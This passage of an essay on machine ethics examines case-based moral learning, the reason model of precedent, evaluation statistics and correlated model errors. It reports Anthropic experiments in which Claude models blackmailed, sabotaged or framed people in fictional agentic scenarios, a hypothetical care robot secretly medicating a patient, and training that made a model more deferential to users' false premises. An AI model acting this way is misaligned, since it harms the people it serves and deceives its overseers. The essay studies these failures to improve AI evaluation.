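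A milder version of the problem has already occurred in models that are not superhuman. Nearly all the training meant to make Anthropic's Claude 4 models harmless consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. That had been enough while people mostly used the models for conversation. But in the fictional dilemmas of the blackmail experiments, the models could send e-mails and act on their own, and some blackmailed an engineer. Anthropic concluded that the main cause was a gap in the harmlessness training, rather than training that had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. In situations the harmlessness training did not cover, the model fell back on patterns from the text it had first learned to predict, which includes a good deal of science fiction about dangerous machines.

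### Choosing by rule and choosing by outcome

Shulman and colleagues borrow a distinction from the computer scientist Gary Drescher. A situation-action machine has rules that link each kind of situation to an action, such as "if the patient refuses, wait an hour and ask again". A choice machine assigns values to outcomes, estimates how likely each outcome is under each option, and picks the option with the highest expected value. If a fire breaks out during the hour's wait, the situation-action machine keeps waiting unless it has a rule about fires, while the choice machine can work out that the patient needs to leave. Many machines fall between the two.

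Shulman and colleagues conclude that a very capable machine should be close to a choice machine, with values that fully reflect humanity's. Muehlhauser and Helm cite them as showing that a machine's goals must be explicit to be safe.

Explicit values can still be wrong, though. Suppose the care robot values harm from a missed dose at −10 and an interruption to the physician at −1, and gives nothing else a value. If it accepts the refusal, there is a 30 per cent chance of harm, so the expected value is 0.3 × (−10) = −3. If it tells the physician, the chance of harm falls to 10 per cent and the expected value is −1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −2. If it stirs the syrup into her juice, she takes the dose and nobody is interrupted, so the expected value is 0. The robot chooses the juice because nobody gave deception a value. This omission is dangerous because the robot can find new means to its goals.

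Muehlhauser and Helm give examples of the same failure on a much larger scale. A machine with the goal of minimising human suffering would apparently do best to kill everyone painlessly. Adding the rule "do not harm humans" would not reliably stop it, because "harm" and "humans" are hard to define precisely, and a clever machine could find ways round a rule that obstructed its goals. Their chapter also gives little argument that safety requires explicit values.

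*Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), a response to a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter, bears on whether recorded reasons are necessary. Hibbard complains that Yudkowsky confused reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, with one particular kind of neural network. Reinforcement learning already separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, as Yudkowsky's own discussions of goals do. Hibbard is right that a machine can both learn and choose by outcome. It can learn from examples which outcomes to value, then use those values to choose among options that no example contained.

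A choice machine separates its motives from its means, but if it learned what to value from pictures of smiles, its motives are still wrong. The novelty argument therefore applies to any choice machine whose values came from cases. Hand-written values also fail in new situations, but because the people writing them didn't foresee what they were leaving out.

Muehlhauser and Helm prefer to specify a procedure instead of a list. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more and had more of the desires they wish they had, and then act on that. They admit that nobody knows whose values to start from, which procedure to use, or how far different people's answers would converge. The procedure would also have to start from evidence about what people value now, and much of that evidence is their judgements about cases.

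### Storing reasons with verdicts

A more modest fix is to keep the stored cases but record why each verdict was right, as courts have long done. The philosopher John Horty, building on work by Grant Lamond, formalized this practice as the reason model of precedent. Its basic idea is that an earlier decision binds a later one if the reasons for the winning side are at least as strong as before and the reasons for the losing side are no stronger.

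Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, explains the theory with an airline that refuses to carry a passenger's pet crocodile. The passenger claims discrimination. The fact that the animal is on a leash or in a cage favours him, and the risk it poses to safety or hygiene favours the airline. The court finds for the airline because of the risk. Later courts can infer from this decision that the risk outweighs the leash or cage.

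The next passenger has a dog that is also leashed and a risk, but it is her assistance animal. The court cannot find for her on the ground that the dog is leashed, because the crocodile case settled that the risk outweighs that reason. It can find for her on the ground that she needs the dog's assistance, a reason the earlier court never weighed. If it does, its decision adds a second priority to the case base, that assistance outweighs the risk. The two priorities are consistent, and later courts must follow both.

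More exactly, a stored case consists of its facts, the reason the court gave, and the outcome. Each fact that matters, called a factor, favours one side. The stored case binds a new one if

- every factor in the stated reason is present in the new case, and
- every factor for the losing side in the new case was already present in the stored one.

A stricter alternative, the result model, ignores the stated reason and requires the new case to have every factor that favoured the winner in the stored case.

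In one of the care robot's stored cases, a patient refused her tablet. Two factors favoured telling the physician: a missed dose could cause a stroke, and she had also missed the previous day's dose. The tablet made her feel sick, which favoured accepting her refusal. The verdict was to tell the physician, and the stated reason was the risk of a stroke.

| New refusal | Does the reason model require telling the physician? | Does the result model? |
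|---|---|---|
| Stroke risk, missed yesterday's dose, no sickness | Yes | Yes |
| Stroke risk, took yesterday's dose, sickness | Yes | No |
| Stroke risk, missed yesterday's dose, sickness, signed statement refusing this drug | No | No |
| No stroke risk, missed yesterday's dose, sickness | No | No |

In the last two rows, either decision would be consistent with the stored case. A program that used case proximity would copy the old verdict in the third row, since the new refusal differs from the stored one in a single feature. The reason model instead shows that nobody has weighed the signed statement against the risk of a stroke, and the robot can refer that question to a person.

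Because of this caution, each case decides very little. Suppose that, of the 20 yes-or-no features the hospital uses to describe refusals, ten favour telling the physician and ten favour accepting. A stored case has four factors for telling her and two for accepting, and the stated reason cites one of the four. The reason model then extends the verdict to 2⁹ × 2² = 2,048 of the 1,048,576 possible combinations, or one in 512. The result model extends it to 2⁶ × 2² = 256. Recording the reason therefore extends the verdict to eight times as many combinations, but more than 99.8 per cent remain open.

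A poorly stated reason would also do harm in the extra cases that the reason model decides. Perhaps the physician cited the risk of a stroke but would not have wanted a call if the patient had taken yesterday's dose. The reason model then gives the wrong verdict in the table's second row, while the result model leaves the question open. People often misreport their reasons. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking why. Very few of the men noticed. The others readily explained why they preferred the woman they had rejected. One of them had chosen a woman with a solemn face, but when shown the other photograph he said he liked that woman's smile.

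Even when the recorded reasons are honest and the verdicts are correct, the model is safe only if its list of factors is adequate. Suppose the physician on duty is the patient's estranged husband, and she doesn't want him to know what she takes. If the list has no factor for this, her case looks exactly like the stored one, and the model requires the robot to e-mail him. The model detects a new situation only when a listed factor appears on the losing side for the first time, so it can't detect one that nobody has found words for. The argument from novelty is mostly about situations of that kind. The model also assumes that each factor always favours the same side, which holists about reasons deny.

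Mullins raises the further difficulty that courts sometimes escape a precedent by reinterpreting it, treating a fact that the earlier court didn't cite as if it had been necessary to the outcome. A later physician could claim, for instance, that the stored refusal depended on the risk of a stroke in a patient who had already missed a dose. Mullins proves that if later courts may do this without limit, the reason model collapses into the result model, and the stated reasons no longer constrain later decisions. He proposes treating such reinterpretation as a form of overruling, which courts may use only under extra conditions. A hospital could forbid its robot to reinterpret stored reasons, but somebody would still have to be able to narrow a reason that was too broad in the first place.

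### A robot that learns reasons

Dargasz based a prototype of her package-carrying robot on Horty's broader theory of how reasons support obligations. The prototype stores its duties as ranked rules, each of which holds unless a weightier one overrides it.

The robot starts with no rules. If it passes a drowning person and continues its delivery, a judge points out that it had a reason to stop, and the robot adds the missing rule. Dargasz also separates deciding what the robot ought to do from getting it to act that way. One component blocks any movement that would push somebody off the bridge, and a neural network learns by trial and error how to carry out a rescue.

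In simulated bridge worlds, the prototype learned the reasons it was meant to learn and acted on them. Dargasz reports that her approach looked promising in a comparison with a popular alternative, which trains a machine to pursue moral and practical rewards together, though the experiments also exposed limitations. The judge was a program with fixed rules, so the prototype recovered reasons that somebody had already written down, in a world with very few morally relevant facts.

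In novel situations, what the robot does before it is corrected matters more. When it has no rule for a situation, it infers no obligation and continues with its task. It treats the absence of a stored reason as permission, whereas a court that finds no binding precedent still has to decide the case and give a reason. If the robot has no rule about drowning, somebody may have to drown before it learns to stop its task. A designer could make the robot stop and ask by default whenever it meets something it has no rule about, but it would still need to notice that the thing was there and might matter.

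### Anthropic's experiments with reasons

Language models can store reasons in ordinary prose, and Anthropic's work on blackmail is the most direct test so far of whether that helps. The researchers used three fictional scenarios in which a model could advance its goals by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of further training and measured how often it took these actions, averaged over the three scenarios. They chose this model because its basic training predated the scenarios' publication, so it could not have read about them.

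| Further training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar traps, with replies that avoid them | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar traps, with replies that also reason about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

For the 15 per cent result, Claude generated scenarios much like the traps, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved properly. In case-based ethics, these are correct verdicts on cases very close to the test, yet training on them removed only a third of the misbehaviour. For the 3 per cent result, the researchers added an instruction when they generated the replies, then deleted it before training. The most effective instruction encouraged the model to admit uncertainty, be open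 about what it was doing and leave final decisions to people. The model's replies reached the same verdict as before but discussed why the alternative would be wrong.

In the advice dataset, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. For example, an engineer at a power company asks how far automatic defences against hackers should act without human approval. These conversations are much less like the traps, in which the model itself has to act, yet they matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The introduction to Anthropic's post gives the resulting rate as zero, but the detailed results imply about 1 per cent.

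Anthropic also used an automated assessment that covers a broader range of misconduct. Training on imitation traps reduced misbehaviour in the traps but not on these held-out measures. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on imitation traps, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often in situations far from that training than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. These two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

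A low rate of misconduct in the traps could mean either that the model had learned something general or that it had learned about traps. A team that trained on cases resembling its own test could no longer tell which. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

It is less certain that the reasons caused the improvement. The instruction that lowered the rate from 15 to 3 per cent changed the whole manner of the replies, including how deferential they were. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each reply with the relevant part of the company's constitution in view. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent, barely better than with no further training, even though the original replies were also thoughtful advice, written under an instruction to follow the constitution. Including some reasons was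 evidently not enough, and the improvement depended on something that the rewriting added. Better reasons are the natural explanation, but consistency or tone might have contributed. A cleaner test would delete only the reasoning from the successful replies and train another copy of the model on what remained.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems. A large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in a model that had started with less training than Sonnet 4, even though none of the text showed the model a trap. In a smaller experiment, listing unneeded tools in the instructions of ordinary training conversations made the model improve faster on the traps. This fits the diagnosis that the original training had been too narrow in format.

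Anthropic tested its own models with its own measures, and Claude wrote most of the training material. The company acknowledges that its tests cover a limited range of failures, that it worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and that it doesn't fully understand why the methods work. The tests also concern acts that almost everyone condemns. They indicate that training can lead a model to apply a clear verdict in an unfamiliar setting, which is most of what a defender of learning from cases needs against the third premise of the novelty argument. They provide much less evidence about situations where the right verdict is unclear.

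### Judgement or rules

Anthropic's constitution, published four months before these results, states the policy behind them. Anthropic prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules, and it tries to explain the rules it does impose. Rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to talk into misconduct. But the people who write them can't foresee every situation, and following a rule where it no longer serves its purpose can do harm.

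The constitution's more unusual argument is that a model may learn more from a rule than the rule itself. Suppose its makers train it to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this plainly won't help the person. The model might infer that it is the kind of system that protects itself at the user's expense, and then behave that way elsewhere. On this account, an unexplained rule acts as an example from which a model may draw the wrong lesson. The constitution presents this as a risk and cites no experiment. The experiments with reasons are at least consistent with it, since replies with the same verdicts but different explanations had very different effects.

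The constitution accepts that firm rules are better where errors are severe enough to make predictability essential, where a model's judgement may not be robust, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. It therefore keeps a few absolute prohibitions. This concedes a lot to critics of learned judgement, because a machine's judgement may not be robust in a wholly new situation.

### Good arguments and good verdicts

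If reasons help, a natural next step is to reward a model for reasoning well. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with a small language model, Gemma-4 4B. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that the duties in each conflicted. The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma, all based on an assigned ethical theory such as utilitarianism. It then compared the arguments in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, and training rewarded the ones it chose.

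When people strongly preferred one of two human-written arguments and the model gave a consistent answer, it chose the same argument 93 per cent of the time. After training, the model became more decisive. On MoralChoice dilemmas without a clear answer, swapping the order of the options reversed its verdict in 6.6 per cent of cases, down from 14.3 per cent. In replies to people seeking advice, evasive answers fell from 25.5 to 6.2 per cent.

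The model's judgement did not improve. When each party to an everyday quarrel told the story, the model sided with the narrator both times in 44.0 per cent of cases, compared with 45.3 per cent before. It accepted the assumptions built into a user's question in 7.5 per cent of posts, up from 5.2 per cent. This rate also rose when a larger model scored the same replies. Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent.

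De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict relies on the most readily available premise, which is usually the one the user supplied. The training penalised indecision but not false premises. A hospital that checked its robot only by reordering the options would see a clear improvement and might well deploy it, even though it now agreed more readily with whoever described the patient.

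This result is compatible with Anthropic's. In Anthropic's experiments, the reasons accompanied verdicts that people had already settled, and Claude revised the replies against a written standard. In the DeepMind experiment, the model learned to argue from any assigned theory, and no outside standard determined which verdict was right. The logic program could confirm that two duties conflicted but couldn't determine which mattered more. Together, the findings suggest that recorded reasons help when something independent of the model supports them, and that the model's own approval of its arguments is a poor substitute. This reading is tentative because the DeepMind team trained only one small model, ran each version of the training once, and used different tests from Anthropic's.

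### Whether examples can teach a machine at all

Some philosophers think that no choice of training data would solve the problem. Joris Graff argued in *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2024) that moral competence depends on an uncodified skill of noticing which features of a situation matter and how. People can acquire this skill partly from examples because they share what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a form of life, the background of common needs, practices and reactions in which their words have a use. A machine that learns from the same examples lacks this background, so it is liable to generalize from them in ways that no person would.

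Wittgenstein's own illustration was a pupil who learns to add two. He writes 2, 4, 6, 8 correctly, but when he passes 1,000 he continues 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and insists that he is going on in the same way. No finite list of examples rules out his interpretation, but other pupils learn the rule anyway because that interpretation never occurs to them. Graff's claim about ethics is close to McDowell's view that only people with certain concerns can learn to apply a word like "cruel" to new cases.

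Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus drew a similar lesson from the tank story, which may not be true. In the passage that Muehlhauser and Helm quote, they conclude that a network will share people's sense of how to generalise only if it also has their common-sense understanding of the world. If the Dreyfuses are right, an explicit goal will not be enough either, because applying it to a new situation requires the same common sense.

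The obvious reply is that language models have absorbed an enormous record of human life, in which people describe their needs and reactions at length. Anthropic's advice experiment partly supports this. A model with no human upbringing learned from conversations about other people's dilemmas and then behaved better in its own, as its makers hoped. The original failure is more favourable to Graff. According to Anthropic, the model took the trap for the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go, whereas an office worker who discovers a colleague's affair already knows the situation is real.

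Graff claims that machines risk generalising badly, so a few successes can't refute him. He allows that moral machines may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where this kind of sensitivity matters less. Routine refusals of medicine might be such an area. But an area stays restricted only while the machine's powers do, and the hospital went beyond that area when it connected the robot to the kitchen.

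## What "performs well most of the time" leaves out

Before the care robot starts work on the wards, the hospital has to decide how good its verdicts must be. Researchers in learned ethics usually measure accuracy, the percentage of test cases on which a system's verdict is acceptable, which usually means that it matches the recorded verdict. The system counts as good enough if its accuracy passes some threshold, such as 95 per cent or the score of people who judged the same cases. Every case counts equally, whether the patient is refusing a vitamin pill or insulin.

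### The case for a high average

The robot would do work that people do now, and people make mistakes too. Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022), in *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*, asked experienced online workers to judge short everyday cases from ETHICS. The workers' judgments matched the recorded verdicts 93.7 per cent of the time.

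The hospital can't wait for a guarantee either. Brundage argues in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations but can't ensure it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. If so, a hospital that insists on certainty will never use a robot, and its patients will keep missing doses that a fallible robot would have caught.

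Waiting for a safer machine can lead to many more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the US policy institute RAND, compared allowing self-driving cars on the road once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. In their models, waiting did not reduce long-term deaths under any of the conditions they explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites 35,200 deaths on US roads in a single year. If cars 10 per cent safer had done all of that driving, about 3,500 of those people would have lived.

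Many errors also do little harm. If the robot bothers the physician about a vitamin pill, she loses two minutes and can tell it not to do it again. Counting errors is a sensible way to measure harm when every error does about the same amount and somebody can correct it.

Kalra and Groves's RAND model counts deaths rather than correct decisions. The model is a reason to use an imperfect machine once the machine does less harm than people do, which high accuracy alone doesn't establish. A car could choose correctly more often than a human driver and still kill more people, if its few mistakes were worse.

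### What one percentage can hide

The first published version of Delphi agreed with held-out verdicts 92.1 per cent of the time, which means 79 disagreements in every 1,000 cases. That percentage would be the same whether all 79 were quibbles about manners or endorsements of violence.

Suppose the hospital tests three robots on 1,000 refusals, of which ten are grave. A wrong verdict does 1 unit of harm in a minor case and 1,000 units in a grave one.

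| Robot | Errors in 990 minor cases | Errors in 10 grave cases | Accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 99% | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 99% | 10,000 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 95% | 50 |

Robot B fails every grave case and still scores 99 per cent. It does a thousand times as much harm as robot A, which has the same score, and 200 times as much as robot C, which would fail a threshold of 96 per cent.

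The natural repair is to weight each error by how bad it is:

expected harm = Σ (probability of an error in case i) × (severity of that error),

where the sum runs over all the cases and the probability takes in both how often the case comes up and how often the robot gets it wrong. Accuracy amounts to the same sum with every severity set at 1. Somebody now has to choose the severities, and deciding how many needless calls to a physician are as bad as one missed dose of insulin is itself a moral judgement. But a hospital that refuses to choose, and reports accuracy instead, has in effect declared the two errors equally bad.

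Some people reject even the weighted sum. In another of Judith Jarvis Thomson's examples, a surgeon can save five patients who need transplants by killing one healthy person for her organs. One death is less harm than five, so by the weighted sum the surgeon should kill her. Most people think this would be wrong, because she has a right not to be killed that the others' needs don't override. Similarly, a robot that secretly medicated hundreds of patients might reduce total harm while wronging every one of them.

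A defender of the sum can't answer the objection by giving the violation of a right a very high severity. If the severity is finite, enough small benefits can still outweigh the violation, and the objector denies that they can. If it is infinite, a robot with a one in two chance of violating a right and a robot with a one in a million chance both have infinite expected harm, so the hospital can no longer prefer the safer one.

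The sum also leaves out who suffers the errors. If all of a robot's mistakes fall on patients who speak little English, its expected harm may equal that of a robot whose mistakes are spread evenly, but those patients would have a complaint that the total doesn't reflect.

### A model that outscored people

Albrecht and colleagues had collected the human score of 93.7 per cent to compare with that of GPT-3, then a leading language model. With each new case, they gave GPT-3 judged examples that shared important words with the case, a crude form of case proximity. This raised the model's score from 92.5 to 94.5 per cent, slightly above the human one. They published the result as a warning, under a title that described such models as unsuited to decisions about ethics and safety.

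Their reason was the kind of mistake the model made. In 59 per cent of its errors, no human judge had disagreed with the recorded verdict. The model rated it acceptable to pack a dog into a suitcase with clothes and gifts, and to make sure a toaster was plugged in while the narrator's brother worked on it.

The workers had explained their answers, so the researchers could also sort the human errors by cause. About 44 per cent came from a different assumption about the situation, and 11 per cent from clicking the wrong button. For example, one worker marked handing a baby a rattlesnake as "not wrong" but wrote that it was criminal. The researchers classed only about 10 per cent of the human errors as simply wrong. So although the model and the workers scored less than a point apart, a hospital would have had much more reason to worry about the model's mistakes.

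Albrecht and colleagues also found that they could reverse the model's verdicts by rewording a case, usually within minutes. In one original, the narrator's friends say he is too drunk to drive home, and he doesn't listen. The model misjudged a new version in which he "drove extremely slowly and carefully" because of their warning. Other people confirmed that the rewordings left the meaning and the right verdict largely unchanged. The examples show that someone with a motive could change a verdict through their choice of words. They don't show how often such failures would occur in ordinary use, because the researchers went looking for them.

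In a follow-up, *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues gave the reworded cases to GPT-4, which got most of them right. It still answered that it was safe to poke someone one inch to the right of the bridge of the nose, where the eye is. The team considered whether models should make such decisions once they were more accurate than people on average, and concluded "Perhaps not yet", because nobody could explain why GPT-4 had improved. GPT-4 is now an old model too, so neither test shows what current systems get wrong. The original conclusion about evidence has held up better. Albrecht and colleagues called a low average error rate "wholly insufficient" grounds for handing over such decisions, and they wanted testers to concentrate on a system's worst performance.

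### When nothing goes wrong in a test

Suppose the robot makes no grave errors in its test. Dividing failures by trials gives an estimated failure rate of zero, which is too optimistic. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same difficulty in reliability engineering, where the standard estimate of the probability of any failure not yet observed is zero.

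A better approach is to ask how high the rate could be without making a clean test surprising. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

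p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials with no failures, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this rule, called the rule of three, for doctors in 1983.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gall bladder operations. None of the reports included an injury to a major blood vessel in which a patient lost a limb or died. Depending on the size of the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100.

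For the care robot, 1,000 clean trials are consistent with a grave-error rate as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a hospital group handling 10,000 refusals a year would see 30 grave errors. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the group would need about 300,000 clean trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number as 299,572.

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade article on an earlier RAND study, developers would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their cars kill no more than 1.09 people per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. The study itself, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, concludes that test-driving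 alone can't provide enough evidence on deaths and injuries. This makes it hard to apply the policy of releasing cars once they are 10 per cent safer than people, because the policy depends on knowing when they are that safe.

Kaur's paper on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output, defends such tests but also sets out their limits. Tests of ordinary size are informative about common failures but nearly useless for rare ones. If a model completes 520 trials without failing, that result favours a failure rate of half a per cent over one of 1 per cent by about 14 to 1, which is strong evidence. The same result favours a rate of 1 in 2,000 over one of 1 in 1,000 by only 1.3 to 1.

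How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand, Kaur calculates that the results must favour the lower rate by 100 to 1. When the higher rate is 1 in 10,000, that takes 92,097 clean trials. If patients suffer while the hospital tests, delay does more harm and the ratio falls. At 10 to 1, 46,049 clean trials would be enough.

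### What counts as a trial

These numbers assume that every trial is independent and comes from real use. Test-makers often save effort by writing a few templates and rewording each one many times. If a model handles one version well, it will probably handle its siblings well too, so the later versions add less information. A standard correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of versions of each template and ρ measures how strongly their results go together. With 25 versions and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 300,000 trials are worth roughly 88,000.

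A language model can give different answers to the same case because it chooses its words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each prompt under 20 settings. A single answer misrepresented the model's usual behaviour on about 7.5 per cent of prompts. Repeating a prompt helps, but a few repetitions will almost certainly miss a very rare failure. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of an unsafe reply with a probability of one in a million, which a tester who samples ten replies is very unlikely to see. A service that sends a million replies a day with that same risk would produce one unsafe reply daily on average.

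The requirement that trials come from real use is the hardest to meet. Without some assumption linking the test to real use, Kaur notes, a clean test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. A model might fail only on a kind of case that is rare in the test but common in use. Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful requests with 9,089 messages from real users. The requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' messages. Most of those messages were ordinary conversation, so the comparison doesn't establish how closely the collections resemble real attacks. This requirement is also why the hospital had to start counting trials again from zero when it connected the robot to the kitchen, which changed how the robot was used.

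The one legitimate way to shrink the task is to test the robot on grave refusals alone, which the hospital can do if it can recognise them in advance. After 300 trials without an error, the error rate on grave refusals is at most about 1 per cent. If 1 refusal in 1,000 is grave, that makes grave errors no more than 1 in 100,000 of all refusals. But collecting a fair sample of 300 grave refusals may then take the records of 300,000 refusals, even if nobody has to judge the rest. The method also misses any harm that begins with a refusal that looked trivial.

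### The same mistake on every ward

Suppose 1,000 physicians each have an independent 1 per cent chance of misjudging a certain kind of refusal. About ten of them will get it wrong. Now suppose 1,000 hospitals use copies of one model that has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging such refusals. The expected number of hospitals that get it wrong is still ten. But because the copies are identical, either all 1,000 will get it wrong or none will, apart from some randomness in their replies.

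Second opinions also lose their value when they come from copies of the same system. If three independent physicians each make a mistake 1% of the time, all three will make it together only once in a million cases (0.01³), whereas three copies with the same error rate will all make it once in a hundred. One advantage of copies is that their maker can correct the mistake in all of them at once, if somebody notices it.

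Buying models from several companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, against the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

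The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates the problem, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and independent judges would tend to choose it too. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on how a researcher defines independence and which models and questions she includes. Still, there is other evidence that models share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Neither study used moral cases, so it is still unclear how far models share moral errors.

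If models share errors, a hospital can't simply have one model check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have given the same ones. They also simulated hiring by 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' choices had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. Some of that agreement may be justified, since competent judges should agree about weak applicants. But an applicant whom the models wrongly reject has few other places to try. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces this concern to a 2021 analysis by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each employer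 and still leave everyone worse off.

### Why grave cases are scarce

Many grave decisions are rare, though some, as in intensive care, are routine. A method that learns from examples has the fewest to learn from in rare cases. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) makes this point about crashes, which form a tiny part of the data used to train self-driving cars. In 2018, a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across the road. Its software had switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object, and it did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The car's makers had not prepared it for this situation, which involved no moral dilemma.

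A random collection of 130,000 cases would contain, on average, 1.3 examples of a kind of refusal that comes up once in 100,000 cases, and there is a 27 per cent chance that it would contain none. Actual case bases are often even less likely to include such rare cases. ETHICS has about 130,000 cases, but its makers preferred uncontroversial ones, which kept many grave ones out.

The usual training method makes matters worse because it also aims to reduce average error. Over 130,000 cases, getting a single one right barely changes that average. Designers can give a grave case 1,000 times the weight, but that risks over-learning unless they have many different grave cases, and records contain few.

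### Dilemmas as tests

A tester could make up for the shortage of hard cases by inventing some. In *Cake, death, and trolleys*, Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018) proposed that researchers share a public collection of ethical dilemmas and use some of them as benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing systems. They built a prototype of the collection.

Bjørgen and colleagues use "dilemma" to cover more than philosophers' cases such as the runaway trolley. They include common-sense dilemmas, which are difficult only for machines, such as whether to bake a user a cake or kill him. They also include dilemmas that exist only because a machine is in charge. For example, a lorry that takes control from its driver whenever people are in its path could prevent a terrorist from running them down, but robbers could also stop it by standing in front of it. They consider the philosophers' dilemmas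 the least interesting as benchmarks, because nobody expects a machine to compare moral theories.

LaCroix calls it a category mistake to check a machine's ethics against moral dilemmas. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a 1967 article on abortion. Readers had fewer settled opinions about trolleys than about abortion, so the example let her ask why causing one death to prevent several seems permissible in some cases and not in others. She answered that the duty not to harm people usually outweighs the duty to help them. A dilemma used this way prompts people to explain their intuitions, and LaCroix holds that it has no right answer by design. Scoring a machine against survey answers to dilemmas therefore measures how closely it matches average opinion. The worry is that a carmaker could then use the score to advertise its cars as ethical.

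Researchers have already moved in this way from describing people's opinions to using them to instruct machines. One of the Moral Machine's makers said its purpose was purely descriptive, but within about a month of publishing its results, three of the makers co-authored a proposal to automate ethical decisions by combining people's votes on such dilemmas.

LaCroix considers the objection that there are no moral facts, so agreement with people is the closest anyone can get to measuring ethics. LaCroix answers that even if this is true, researchers often present their results as measuring more than agreement. In a related paper, LaCroix notes that AI research has no accepted standard for measuring how ethical a system is.

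This argument doesn't require that dilemmas have no right answer, only that the markers don't know it, because then they can't mark the test. A very hard question may have an answer that nobody has established, and LaCroix allows that dilemmas could serve as tests if philosophers ever settled which moral theory was correct.

The objection therefore counts against using trolley cases as benchmarks but hardly applies to the common-sense cases. Everyone knows whether to bake the cake, so a machine that gets this wrong is unfit for use, though getting it right doesn't prove much. The lorry case falls in between. Bjørgen and colleagues hope that such cases will reveal both which values a machine applies and how good its ethical reasoning is. A tester can learn which values it applies without knowing the right answer, by varying the size of the crowd or the danger to the driver and seeing when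 the lorry takes control. But she can't grade the reasoning until people agree on what the lorry should do.

The hospital can divide its cases the same way, scoring the robot only on those where the physicians agree. The scored test can include a confused patient who refuses insulin, because they agree that the robot must call them. It should leave out a clear-headed man who refuses insulin after a bereavement, since the physicians disagree about him and the score would depend on which of them wrote the answer key. They can still run his case, read what the robot would do, and decide whether they are prepared to take responsibility for it.

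## Stricter standards for high-stakes use

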